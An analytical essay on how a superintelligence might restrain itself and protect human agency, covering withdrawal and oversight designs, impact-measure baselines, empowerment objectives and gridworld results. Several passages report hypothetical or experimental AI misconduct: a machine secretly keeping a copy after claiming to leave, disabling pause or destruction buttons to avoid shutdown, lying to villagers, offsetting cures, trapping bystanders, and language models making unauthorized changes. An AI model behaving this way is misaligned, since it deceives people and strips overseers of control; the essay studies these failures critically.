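A superintelligence could withdraw within an hour and still decide the next thousand years. If it can foresee where each possible act would lead, it chooses the history that follows when it chooses the act. The AI that uses a prediction of a man's earnings to set its $250 gift does the same thing on a small scale.

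The most obvious way for a superintelligence to act once and then withdraw is to set lasting rules. Yudkowsky expected humanity's improved wishes to produce a bill of rights, which might permanently bind every later system that people voted for, even if they changed their minds. He thought people might want this in order to rule out the very worst futures.

He also gave a good reason to be wary of it. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Many would have been horrified, and he thought that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If a superintelligence had turned the settled opinions of 1800 into permanent rules and then deleted itself, later generations would have had no way to correct them, whereas a superintelligence that stayed could have changed the rules.

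One remedy is for the machine to look less far ahead. A commenter on Arbital's article on task-directed AGI explains that a genie achieves short-term goals without forecasting events a million years away, and people have to work out where those goals will lead. A superintelligence that chose its act this way wouldn't be selecting the distant future, but it might miss a disaster that its act would cause in two hundred years. It could look further ahead, but only to check for disasters. Yudkowsky similarly proposed that preventing a particular outcome should require less agreement than steering humanity towards one. Where people's future wishes were unpredictable, he wanted the machine to leave their options open.

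The machine could also give its rules an expiry date, so that each one lapsed after, say, fifty years unless people voted to renew it. This would have helped the Americans of 1850 if everyone affected by the rules could vote. But a superintelligence that could predict the votes might arrange its first act to produce the results it wanted, so expiry dates work best with a limit on how far ahead it plans.

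### Knowing that it has gone

Descartes' argument would let a superintelligence be certain that it still exists, but it gives people no way to be certain that the AI is gone. The AI could hide a copy of itself where nobody would think to look, and it might not regard this as breaking its promise to withdraw. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an AI with unusual views about personal identity might regard splitting into two new AIs as a kind of death.

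A superintelligence that hid for people's own good, like the protector god, could announce its departure and stay. Its benevolence alone would therefore not be enough reason to take its word. People who believed a false announcement would have less control over their future than they thought. If the machine really had left, those who suspected that it was still there might take risks in the hope of rescue.

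An official way to bring the machine back might reduce the suspicion. People could keep a single copy, switched off, in a place that any country could inspect, and restart it only if two-thirds of countries agreed. Inspectors still couldn't prove that no other copy existed, but the machine would have less reason to hide one. But the stored copy would be a constant temptation. According to Arbital's article, a sovereign creates moral hazard mainly while people are developing it, whereas an AI that takes orders tempts its users for as long as they use it. Every serious crisis would bring demands to restart the machine, and a catastrophe that destroyed most governments might leave nobody able to do so.

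People could instead give the machine a fixed term, after which it would shut down unless enough of them voted to keep it. In *Failed Utopia #4-2*, by contrast, the machine stays until nearly everyone asks it to die. People would vote only on whether the machine continued, not on what it did. Yudkowsky set a similar limit for the programmers of his initial dynamic, who could switch it off before it was finally set in motion but could not steer it.

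The danger is that people would renew the term every time. Conitzer describes a society that comes to depend on a powerful AI, perhaps for its survival, and is in trouble when the AI finally manages to shut itself down. Voters in such a society would have little real choice about renewing the term. A short first term would give them less time to forget how to manage on their own. The AI could also switch itself off for a month each year so that they found out what they still couldn't do without it.

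## What counts as not interfering

Every design so far requires a superintelligence to leave some part of human life alone, so it would have to know what counts as interfering. Interfering means changing how things would otherwise have gone, so it always involves a comparison with an imagined course of events, which researchers call the baseline. Two people who agree about everything a machine did can still disagree about whether it interfered if they have different baselines in mind.

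The most exact definitions of a baseline come from research on side effects. A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way because its instructions don't mention vases. Researchers tried to prevent this with a general penalty for changing the world, so they had to define what counts as a change. Their work was meant for machines with incomplete instructions, but a benevolent machine that limits itself would need the same definition.

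### Acting and letting happen

In ordinary life, the baseline is usually what would have happened if someone had done nothing. Most people therefore think it is worse to push a stranger into a river than to leave him in it. People who do nothing also tend to have good excuses, such as not knowing that anyone was drowning or not swimming well enough to help. A superintelligence would seldom have either excuse. If it foresees that a bridge will collapse tomorrow and says nothing, it has compared two futures and chosen the one with the collapse.

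*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two ways of defining harm. On the causal account, a decision harms someone if it is a cause of the harm. On the counterfactual account, it harms them if they would have been better off without it. Rust caused the bridge to collapse, so the machine's silence may not have been a cause. But the people on the bridge would have been better off if the machine had spoken, so on the counterfactual account its silence harmed them. A superintelligence that used this account and tried never to harm anyone would have to prevent nearly every misfortune, so it could not limit how much it interfered.

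Research on side effects settles by definition whether letting harm happen counts as interfering. A reader of *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), by the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna (Vika), asked whether the measures treat doing nothing differently when someone will die as a result. Krakovna replied that they don't, because a death that would have happened if nobody had deployed the machine is not part of the machine's impact. This rule is sensible for a cleaning robot. But it would allow a superintelligence to let anything happen that would have happened without it, and it doesn't explain why that would be acceptable.

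A better justification comes from the test that readers proposed for the $250 gift, which is to consider what the machine would have done if people had chosen differently. If a town votes against repairing its bridge, and the machine would have stood aside whichever way the vote went, the outcome depends on the town, even if the machine foresaw it.

### Three baselines in one valley

Suppose the people of a valley are about to build a dam. A disease is spreading there, and they ask a superintelligence to cure it and leave everything else alone. Researchers have proposed three main baselines the superintelligence could use to work out what "everything else" would have been like.

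The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the machine began work. The river had no dam then, so a dam counts as a change and the machine has a reason to stop people from building one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) calls this problem interference. It applies to anything irreversible that people do, such as eating a meal.

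The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the machine had never acted. People would have built the dam anyway, so the machine has no reason to stop them. But without the machine, the disease would have killed many of them. Every survivor, and every child the survivors have, makes the valley less like the baseline. Once the machine has received its reward for the cure, it can reduce its penalty by undoing the cure's later effects, which researchers call offsetting. For example, it could discourage the survivors from having children or, in the crudest case, bring back the disease.

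The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the machine did nothing from this step on. The survivors are already alive, so the machine gains nothing by undoing the cure, and it has no reason to stop the dam either. But suppose it had to cut a road through a hillside to deliver the medicine, and the next heavy rain will bring the hillside down on the village. If the machine forecasts the landslide, it is penalized when it cuts the road. After that, the landslide is part of the baseline, so the machine has no reason to prevent it and might even be penalized again for shoring up the hillside. Vika's example is a car that has already accelerated towards a red light, where braking would count as a departure from the default.

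| Baseline | What the machine compares the valley with | What it has a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The valley on the day it began | Stop the dam |
| Inaction | The valley if it had never acted | Undo the later effects of the cure |
| Stepwise inaction | The valley if it does nothing from now on | Let the landslide happen |

People sometimes want offsetting. They would like the machine to shore up the hillside but not to reverse the cure. Vika suggested returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the machine for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose the reward if it brought back the disease. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that the machine would then have a reason to avoid being shut down, because it would keep collecting rewards after finishing its work. They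 suggest separating the consequences of completing the task, which the machine should leave alone, from the effects of the steps it took to complete it. This works well in the valley, where the survivors' children are a consequence of the cure but the landslide is not. However, it requires a causal map of the valley, and Lindner and colleagues left open how to handle tasks that have no definite end.

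### How to measure a change

A baseline only gives the machine something to compare the world with. It also needs a way to measure how far the world has moved from it. Krakovna and colleagues measure the loss of possible futures, which they call relative reachability:

*d*(*c*, *b*) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*c*, *x*), 0)

Here *c* is the current state of the world, *b* is the baseline state, and *N* is the number of possible states. Σ runs over every possible state *x*. *R*(*b*, *x*) is how easily the machine could get from *b* to *x*. If the quickest route takes *n* steps, *R* equals γ^*n*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If no route exists, *R* is 0. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count. The machine's total reward is its reward for the task minus β × *d*, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

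Suppose the machine itself is thinking of building a dam on a river that would otherwise stay wild. It could remove a small dam later, but not a large one, which may eventually fill with silt. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| State to reach | From the wild river (baseline) | From the small dam | From the large dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild river | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Small dam | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
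| Large dam | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Large dam full of silt | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The small dam makes only the wild river harder to reach, so *d* is 0.1/4, or 0.025. The large dam makes both the wild river and the small dam unreachable, so *d* is (1 + 0.9)/4, or 0.475. The machine would need a much larger reward to build the large dam.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the machine a set of extra goals that it never actually pursues. It pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue them:

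Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The current state is *s*, the action is *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the machine could expect under extra goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Rewards count for less the later they come. The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count, and Σ adds up the changes for all the extra goals. The machine then acts on an adjusted reward:

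*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the real task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scale(*s*) is the sum of all the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the extra goals.

Say there are three extra goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 to the machine if it does nothing, and 4, 9 and 4 if it builds a dam. The penalty is 6 + 3 + 0 = 9 and the scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues normally used, the machine loses 0.67 × 9/20, or about 0.30. If the dam earns a reward of 1, the machine keeps about 0.70, so it builds the dam.

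Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses in a machine's ability to pursue goals, because a machine that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize the machine for avoiding shutdown. Counting gains would also suit a restrained superintelligence, because it discourages the machine from gathering power that its task doesn't need.

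### The early experiments

Both groups tested their measures in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds in which a program moves one square at a time. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the program walks to a goal square. It can reach the goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, the program took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. It left the sushi alone with the other two baselines.

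In another test, the program earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. With the inaction baseline, many versions saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. No version did this with the stepwise baseline.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests, including one with a vase on a belt and one with an off switch. The full version of AUP passed all five, while versions that changed one design choice failed at least one. The version with the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt, and the version that counted only losses disabled the off switch. The extra goals could be random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects, probably because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

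These results show how each baseline can go wrong, but we can't conclude much from them about large worlds. Krakovna and colleagues calculated how reachable every state was from every other, which they acknowledged would be impossible in anything much bigger than a grid. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave, but penalizes only bad effects. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends AUP to machines that can't observe everything. It ranks AUP fourth of five goals, after deferring to people, preserving the off switch and telling the truth, but before the task itself.

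Nayebi's comparison uses an imaginary action that leaves the world as it is. No action does this in a valley where people keep building while the machine waits. If the machine compared the valley each evening with how it was that morning, it would count the day's work on the dam as its own effect. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) deals with this by subtracting a reference forecast from the forecast for each action. The difference is positive for events the action makes more likely, negative for events it makes less likely, and zero for whatever would have happened anyway.

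### Whose options, and whose choice

For a superintelligence trying to protect people's agency, the main problem with both formulas is that they measure the machine's options instead of people's. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, AUP protects the agent's own options. Reachability likewise depends on what the machine could do. In the valley, the large dam had a penalty of 0.475 because the machine couldn't remove it. If the machine becomes powerful enough to remove it in one step, the wild river can be reached again in one step and the small dam in two, so the penalty falls to about 0.048. The residents still can't remove the dam themselves. The more powerful the machine, the less its penalty reflects what people have lost. An obvious fix is to measure people's power instead, which other researchers have tried to do.

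The formulas also don't account for who decided on a change. Suppose the residents are about to build the dam, and the machine persuades them not to by exploiting their fears. The stepwise baseline registers an effect because the river stays wild. It would register an effect of the same size if the residents had changed their minds after the machine answered an engineer's honest question. The residents keep their agency only in the second case, but the river ends up in the same state in both.

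Impact penalties also don't distinguish good changes from bad ones unless someone supplies values. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller has to minimize the weight of its waste. It might choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too. A superintelligence that is already benevolent could tell poison from oxygen, but if it acted on every such judgement, it would again be improving everything it could.

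Lindner and colleagues conclude that the more accurately a machine predicts, the more a penalty of this kind pushes it towards doing nothing. Weather and other chaotic systems respond to tiny disturbances, so a machine that could trace every consequence would find that speaking a sentence today changes which storms happen next year. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories. Speaking a sentence may change which days are stormy without making storms more likely.

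*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) judges an AI by whether its changes were authorized rather than by how much it changed. The paper tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of permitted changes, and any other change counted as collateral damage, however small. For example, a model might reply to a customer as requested but also add a comment to an internal ticket. Models overstepped in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 5.5% to 25.9%. When a request was ambiguous, they acted without permission 38.8% of the time, although their instructions told them to ask.

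This definition fits agency much better, because people decide what the machine may do. In the valley, the residents authorized a cure but not a road through the hillside. But a superintelligence could do so many things that nobody could list all the permitted ones. The definition also covers only what a machine does, so a machine that kept quiet about the landslide would count as not interfering.

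### When doing nothing is not neutral

All the inaction baselines depend on the machine having some harmless way to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues observe that a machine driving a car on a motorway has none, since letting go of the wheel would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that the machine can also go unpenalized for damage it does. On a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car at the next bend and spill any coffee in it, so the machine isn't penalized for spilling the coffee itself.

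A superintelligence that ran the valley's hospital would be in the same position. If it stopped, many patients would die. With that as the baseline, it could make all sorts of decisions for the patients without seeming to take anything from them, because they would have lost more without it. Under this baseline, the machine has more freedom to decide for people when they depend on it more.

Waiting can also influence people. Nayebi cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that an assistant conveys information by waiting for a human's decision. If the valley's people know that the machine usually warns them of disasters, they will take its silence about the dam as approval. Even the machine's existence can influence them. Lindner and colleagues note that some researchers define inaction as never having deployed the machine, rather than deploying it and having it do nothing. Perhaps the residents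 chose a risky site for the dam only because they expected the machine to rescue them.

One solution is to choose a sensible baseline by hand, such as "keep the car on the road". *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging AI agents for risky actions, using a contract that defines in advance what counts as doing nothing so that the operator can't pick a more convenient baseline after seeing the charge. A superintelligence would need a similar rule, because otherwise it could choose whichever baseline made its plans look modest. For the hospital, the contract might specify that the machine continues existing treatments and leaves new decisions to doctors. People would then be openly deciding what is normal, and they would have to revise the baseline as the hospital changed.

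Another option is to compare the machine's behaviour with that of an agent that always delegates to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that uses this comparison to judge how well an agent performs, but it could also be used to measure interference. The valley's baseline would be whatever the residents would do if every decision were theirs. That is close to what a defender of agency wants, as long as the residents still have the skills they need, such as knowing how to run a hospital.

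### Non-interference between states

An older, political idea of non-interference concerns who has the right to decide, not how much changes. Under Westphalian sovereignty, named after peace treaties of 1648, each state governs its own territory and other states keep out of its internal affairs. A country could dam every river that flows entirely within its borders, and the change to the landscape alone would not give its neighbours the right to stop it.

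Discussions of far superior beings more often invoke the Prime Directive from *Star Trek*. According to Wikipedia's *Prime Directive*, it prohibits starship crews from interfering with the internal development of alien civilizations, particularly those below a certain level of technology. *Temporal Prime Directive* (2009), a fan's blog post, compares it to Westphalian sovereignty. VoegelinView's *Artificial Super Intelligence and the AI Apocalypse* suggests that technologically and morally advanced aliens would probably invent something similar, but this guess about aliens applies poorly to a machine that people have built.

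A starship crew can ask what would have happened if it had never arrived, and it can leave. But a superintelligence would itself be a product of human development. If people built it because they wanted its help, refusing to share any advanced technology, as the Prime Directive would require, would override their decision. Sovereignty has a different weakness. It protects governments, so rulers who tortured the minds in a sealed polis could call the torture an internal affair.

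Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New ‘Prime Directive’* (2012) calls the Directive "a flawed but useful ethical principle" that needs extensive revision. A version for superintelligence would at least have to specify whose internal affairs the machine must stay out of. Suppose most of the valley votes for the dam, but forty families would lose their homes. If the machine stays out of the valley's affairs, the majority can flood the families' land, but if it protects each family's control over its own home, it has to stop the dam.

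## Making human agency the machine's objective

Measuring the machine's own options reveals little about what people have lost, so several researchers have tried rewarding a machine for what people are able to do. Such a machine wouldn't need to learn what anyone wants. It would unlock doors, clear roads and teach skills because these let people reach more of the futures they might choose. A machine that tries to work out people's goals may guess wrong and push them towards something they never wanted. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum essay, argues more broadly that power helps with nearly every long-term goal, so a machine that gives people power helps them whatever their goals are.

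### Counting reachable futures

In 2005 the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of power that they called empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their definition as the maximum mutual information between a sequence of actions and what the agent observes directly afterwards. Later work often uses the resulting state of the world instead of the observation:

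*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the current state, *A* is the sequence of actions and *S*′ is the state that follows. The mutual information *I* measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the next state. It depends on how often the person takes each action, so the definition takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions. Empowerment therefore describes what a person could do, regardless of what they are likely to do.

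In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can reach 8 states has 3 bits, and opening a door that lets them reach 16 raises this to 4. If a helper settles the outcome itself, every action the person takes leads to the same state, so they have log₂ 1, or 0 bits. If an AI always brings the man's total up to $1,000,000, he has 0 bits of influence over that total unless he can earn more than that himself.

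Unreliable results also lower the figure. Two buttons with different results give 1 bit if they always work, but 0.53 bits if each produces the other's result 10% of the time. An introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013), adds that the agent must be able to perceive its influence, so changes that a person could never detect don't count.

### Help without knowing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment when the person's goal was unknown. Exact empowerment takes a lot of computing, so the assistant instead simulates the person acting at random and measures how widely the final states vary. They reported the first successful use of the idea with real people, although their assistant could not outperform one that knew the goal. This measure can also mislead, because a person who can reach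 only two distant towns may score higher than one who can reach twenty nearby shops.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) proved that over a long enough period, the empowerment objective sets a lower bound on a measure of how well the person does by their own standards. This is the best theoretical argument for the approach, but the proof assumes a uniform distribution over what the person might want. Real wishes are much more concentrated; for example, far more people want clean water than want to rearrange gravel.

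*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant. The programmer tends to have a real decision to make where a language model cannot confidently predict what comes next, so the assistant helps the programmer reach those points. If it then stops and lets the programmer decide, its behavior is close to restraint.

### Options nobody wants

Empowerment counts useless options as much as valuable ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this can make a machine choose a less useful kind of help, however large the difference in usefulness.

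In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot blocks all four goals but provides a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, which is 9 bits. Another robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they choose. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, so there are only 13 possible histories. That is about 3.7 bits, so a machine that maximized empowerment would provide the switches instead.

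Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that measuring how clearly events reflect what a person was trying to do also fails. If a machine always delivers the goal you weren't pursuing, an observer can work out your goal just as easily as if it had delivered the right one. They conclude that guarantees have to start from whether people attain their goals.

### Counting goals that people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had already proposed a measure of this kind. They treat a goal as a set of states that a person might want to bring about. The machine has a model of how the person would behave if they had each goal, but forms no belief about which one they actually have. A person's power in bits is:

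*W*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *V*(*s*, *g*)^ζ

*V*(*s*, *g*) is the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if they pursued it, allowing for their habits, mistakes and beliefs about other people. The sum Σ covers every possible goal. Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1, normally at 2, so that reliable options count for more than gambles. The table compares their measure with empowerment for eight possible outcomes, each of which is a possible goal.

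| Who settles the outcome | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| The person, but a lottery replaces half of their choices | 0.78 bits | 1.34 bits |
| The machine, which always picks the same outcome | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A lottery | 0 bits | −3 bits |

The person has no influence in either of the last two rows, but, oddly, the machine scores better by imposing one outcome than by leaving the matter to chance.

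The measure also needs a list of goals. If the list includes every state of the world, flipping a useless switch counts as a goal and the original problem returns. If the list includes only things worth wanting, the machine relies on a judgement about people's values, which the approach was meant to avoid. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw up the list from general statistics about human goals, so the machine wouldn't need data about individuals. That seems workable for common goals but would do little for someone whose aims are unusual. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a machine maximizing this kind of measure can game the choice of its own goals, and they don't claim that any of the measures is safe as an objective by itself.

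### Sharing power between people

A machine that serves many people needs a way to compare a gain for one with a loss for another. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power into a single score:

*U*(*s*) = −(Σ *X*^(−ξ))^η

*X* is 2^*W*, roughly the number of goals a person can reliably reach, and Σ now runs over people. With ξ = 1, as in the paper, each person adds 1/*X* to a total that the machine tries to keep low. A person who can reach one goal adds 1, while a person who can reach a hundred adds 0.01, so helping those with the least power usually lowers the total most. The exponent η, slightly above 1, discourages the machine from giving people very little power now in return for a lot later.

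Suppose the machine tries to minimize a total to which each person adds 1 divided by their number of options. If Anna and Ben have two options each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the machine takes away one of Anna's options, she alone adds 1, so no number of extra options for Ben can bring the total back down to 1. Heitzig and Potham wanted this protection for a person's last real choice.

But the protection fails when more people benefit. If Carl also has two options, the total starts at 1.5. If Anna then loses her choice while Ben and Carl get a hundred options each, the total falls to 1.02, which the machine counts as an improvement. A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the general condition. Gains to *k* other people who start with two options each can't outweigh the loss of one person's last choice if *k* is no more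 than 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. With ξ that high, one person with two options would outweigh half a million people with three, and the machine would ignore nearly everyone except the least powerful.

### Why the maximization is soft

Heitzig and Potham's machine doesn't always take the action with the highest score. It chooses among actions at random, with better ones more likely:

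probability of action *a* ∝ (−*Q*(*s*, *a*))^(−β)

*Q* is the action's expected long-term score, which is always negative, and β sets how strongly the machine favours better actions. With β = 5, the value in their experiment, a machine choosing between actions scored −1 and −1.1 picks the better one 62% of the time. If the worse score is −2, it does so 97% of the time.

The randomness is partly meant to let the machine explore and improve its model of the world. It is also a precaution, because the measure may omit an important aspect of power, and a machine that maximized the score might ruin that aspect. Randomness helps most when several actions have similar scores. It doesn't make the machine less intrusive, because the machine will still most likely choose a drastic action if that action scores much better than the others.

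### What such a machine would do

Heitzig and Potham worked out the machine's likely behaviour in small mathematical models, and several results would suit people who want to run their own lives. For example, a machine maximizing empowerment would offer as many options as it could, but theirs would limit the number to avoid overwhelming people. The best number is about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β now measures how reliably the person picks what they want. With ζ = 2, this gives about 6 options when β is 2 and 19 when it is 3.

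The machine would also ask people to confirm some orders. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. In the 2026 paper's model, asking for one confirmation raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, so the machine asks once and then obeys.

The machine would also make binding commitments. In the 2025 model, people expect the worst action the machine hasn't ruled out, so the machine can increase their power by ruling actions out, for example by labelling its buttons and always following the labels. This gives a mathematical reason for the stable rules that *Free to Optimize* recommends.

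Other results are less welcome. The machine would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might even disable the pause button if it thought its help was valuable enough. It could therefore refuse to withdraw on the grounds that staying gave people more power, even though they had decided to manage without it.

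The machine might also deceive people about one another. Suppose villagers would keep a shared well clean only if they expected their neighbours to do so. The machine could falsely tell everyone that their neighbours were cooperating, and more people would then get clean water. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for such false beliefs, but they say it isn't clear that the behaviour is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's power overall. Anyone who values agency should find it undesirable, because although the villagers can reach more of their goals, they no longer decide how to treat one another based on what is true.

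The 2025 paper also includes one experiment, in a gridworld where a locked door separates a simulated person from the square they want to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a machine can learn a useful sequence of actions from the measure alone. But the experiment used only one maze and one person, so it couldn't test how the machine would divide power between people. The 2026 paper leaves further experiments to a companion paper.

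### When helping one person disempowers another

Earlier experiments on empowerment usually involved one assistant and one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander. In its gridworlds, the assistant tries to increase the user's options while the user and the bystander try to reach a star, in some grids after touching a key. They can stand on the star at the same time, so they aren't competing for it. Yang and colleagues trained assistants with four objectives: estimated empowerment, Du and colleagues' substitute for it, the number of reachable states, and how unpredictable the user's final state would be if the user moved at random.

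All four objectives led the assistant to reduce the bystander's power in each of four example grids. In one, it freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside without pushing the box. When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In another grid, it could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do this more often as training went on. Nobody had rewarded it for harming the bystander, but people in these grids can't walk through each other, so a frozen bystander may have been less likely to get in the user's way.

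Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of one grid by moving the key and the star. The assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box. We can't tell from these numbers how often this would happen elsewhere, because Yang and colleagues designed the grids with a narrow passage and started the user trapped in a corner. But the results do show that helping one person can harm another even when their goals don't conflict.

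Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment mostly solved the problem. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost power, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest. However, the user reached the star significantly less often.

A simple sum can still favour the user too much. If the user goes from 3 bits to 5 while the bystander falls from 2 to 1, the sum rises from 5 to 6. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, this is a loss, because the total of 1/*X* rises from about 0.38 to 0.53. Their approach therefore seems more promising, but they haven't reported testing it in these grids.

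Counting everyone's power doesn't settle how to treat power over other people. A ruler who can imprison anyone can bring about many outcomes that his subjects can't. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives little credit for extra options to someone who already has plenty, and it counts what the prisoners lose. But it calculates each person's chances by averaging over the goals others might have. If imprisoning a particular farmer serves only one of the ruler's thousand possible goals, the threat barely reduces the farmer's measured power, even if fear of prison governs the farmer's life. The 2026 paper does not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power. A machine meant to protect agency would have to give much less credit, or none, for options to control someone else.

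### People who want fewer options

People give up options for something they value more when they marry, take monastic vows or spend their savings on a long journey. A machine that maximized their future options would have a reason to discourage these choices. In his reply to the forum essay, Zhao gives the extreme case of a machine that keeps alive someone who wants to die, because death would end all their options. He argues that human empowerment "is not a safe target for optimization/maximization" and that a machine must balance it against what people want.

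One reply is that the ability to bind yourself is also an option. Heitzig and Potham's measure can include "being married for life" as a goal, so a machine that made such promises impossible would reduce people's power. But a person's measured power would still fall once they made the promise, which would give the machine some reason to steer them away from making it. It would be better to count the choice when people make it and not lower their measured power afterwards because of what they chose. The machine would then have to distinguish options people chose to give up from options they lost.

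The measure covers every goal a person might have, so their score also stays the same if the machine talks them out of one goal and into another. The machine that frightened the valley's residents out of building a dam would leave their power intact, because they could still build it if they wanted to.

Existing AI systems give some reason to worry about influence of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that the assistants have a meaningful potential to disempower people. It warns that training assistants for short-term user satisfaction may undermine users' long-term power, and recommends assistants that help people think more clearly and act on their own values. Heitzig and Potham's measure would detect some loss of clarity, since confused people reach fewer of their goals, but it would not detect whether someone's values had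 been replaced.

### Maximizing how free people feel

Asking people how free they feel would take their actual values into account. *Freedom Is All We Need*, another forum proposal, would give everyone a freedom score between 0 and 1 and have superintelligences maximize the total. Older people's scores would count for more, up to a certain age. People might rate their freedom from 1 to 10 and divide 100 points among their values. The proposal assumes that people feel free when they can act on what they value, so a monk who is content with his vows could score highly.

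A superintelligence could raise the scores more easily by drugging people or persuading them that they were free. The proposal therefore forbids it to lie and lists other actions it may not take, however much they would raise the total. If people asked whether they were living in a simulation, it would have to tell them, and their scores would presumably drop. This improves on Tegmark's protector god, which also preserves people's feeling of control but hides from them, although the rule against lying protects only people who think to ask.

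A commenter objected that one person's freedom to bring about a future conflicts with another's freedom to prevent it. He also imagined someone who wants something on Monday and complains about its consequences on Tuesday, and who could use most of the common resources if the superintelligence kept attending to the complaints. The proposal's defender answered that the superintelligence could look for compromises, meeting perhaps 70% of each person's values at first and more later. That might work for a dispute over noise, but the two sides in a vote on independence can't both get 70% of what they want.

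### An objective that gives reasons to act

A machine that maximizes people's agency may be extremely active. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximize their own empowerment, which led them to do things such as build a house in Crafter, a simple survival game. The theory also predicts that such agents will gather resources and alter their surroundings. A superintelligence that maximized people's power instead of its own would have similar reasons to build and gather on their behalf, and it might gain more power than they did in the process. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a machine that does research and shares all its results, some of which only the machine can understand.

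A machine with this objective isn't restraining itself, because it never declines to bring about anything it counts as good. The robot in the maze moved out of the doorway only because standing there reduced the person's power. If it could have increased that power further by rebuilding the maze, it would have had a reason to, even if the person liked the maze as it was.

People's measured power also includes whatever the machine does for them, so someone who can get anything by asking but can do nothing alone counts as very powerful. To discourage this dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against people. It would then have a reason to teach people to manage without it. A guardian might switch itself off for a month each year for a similar purpose.

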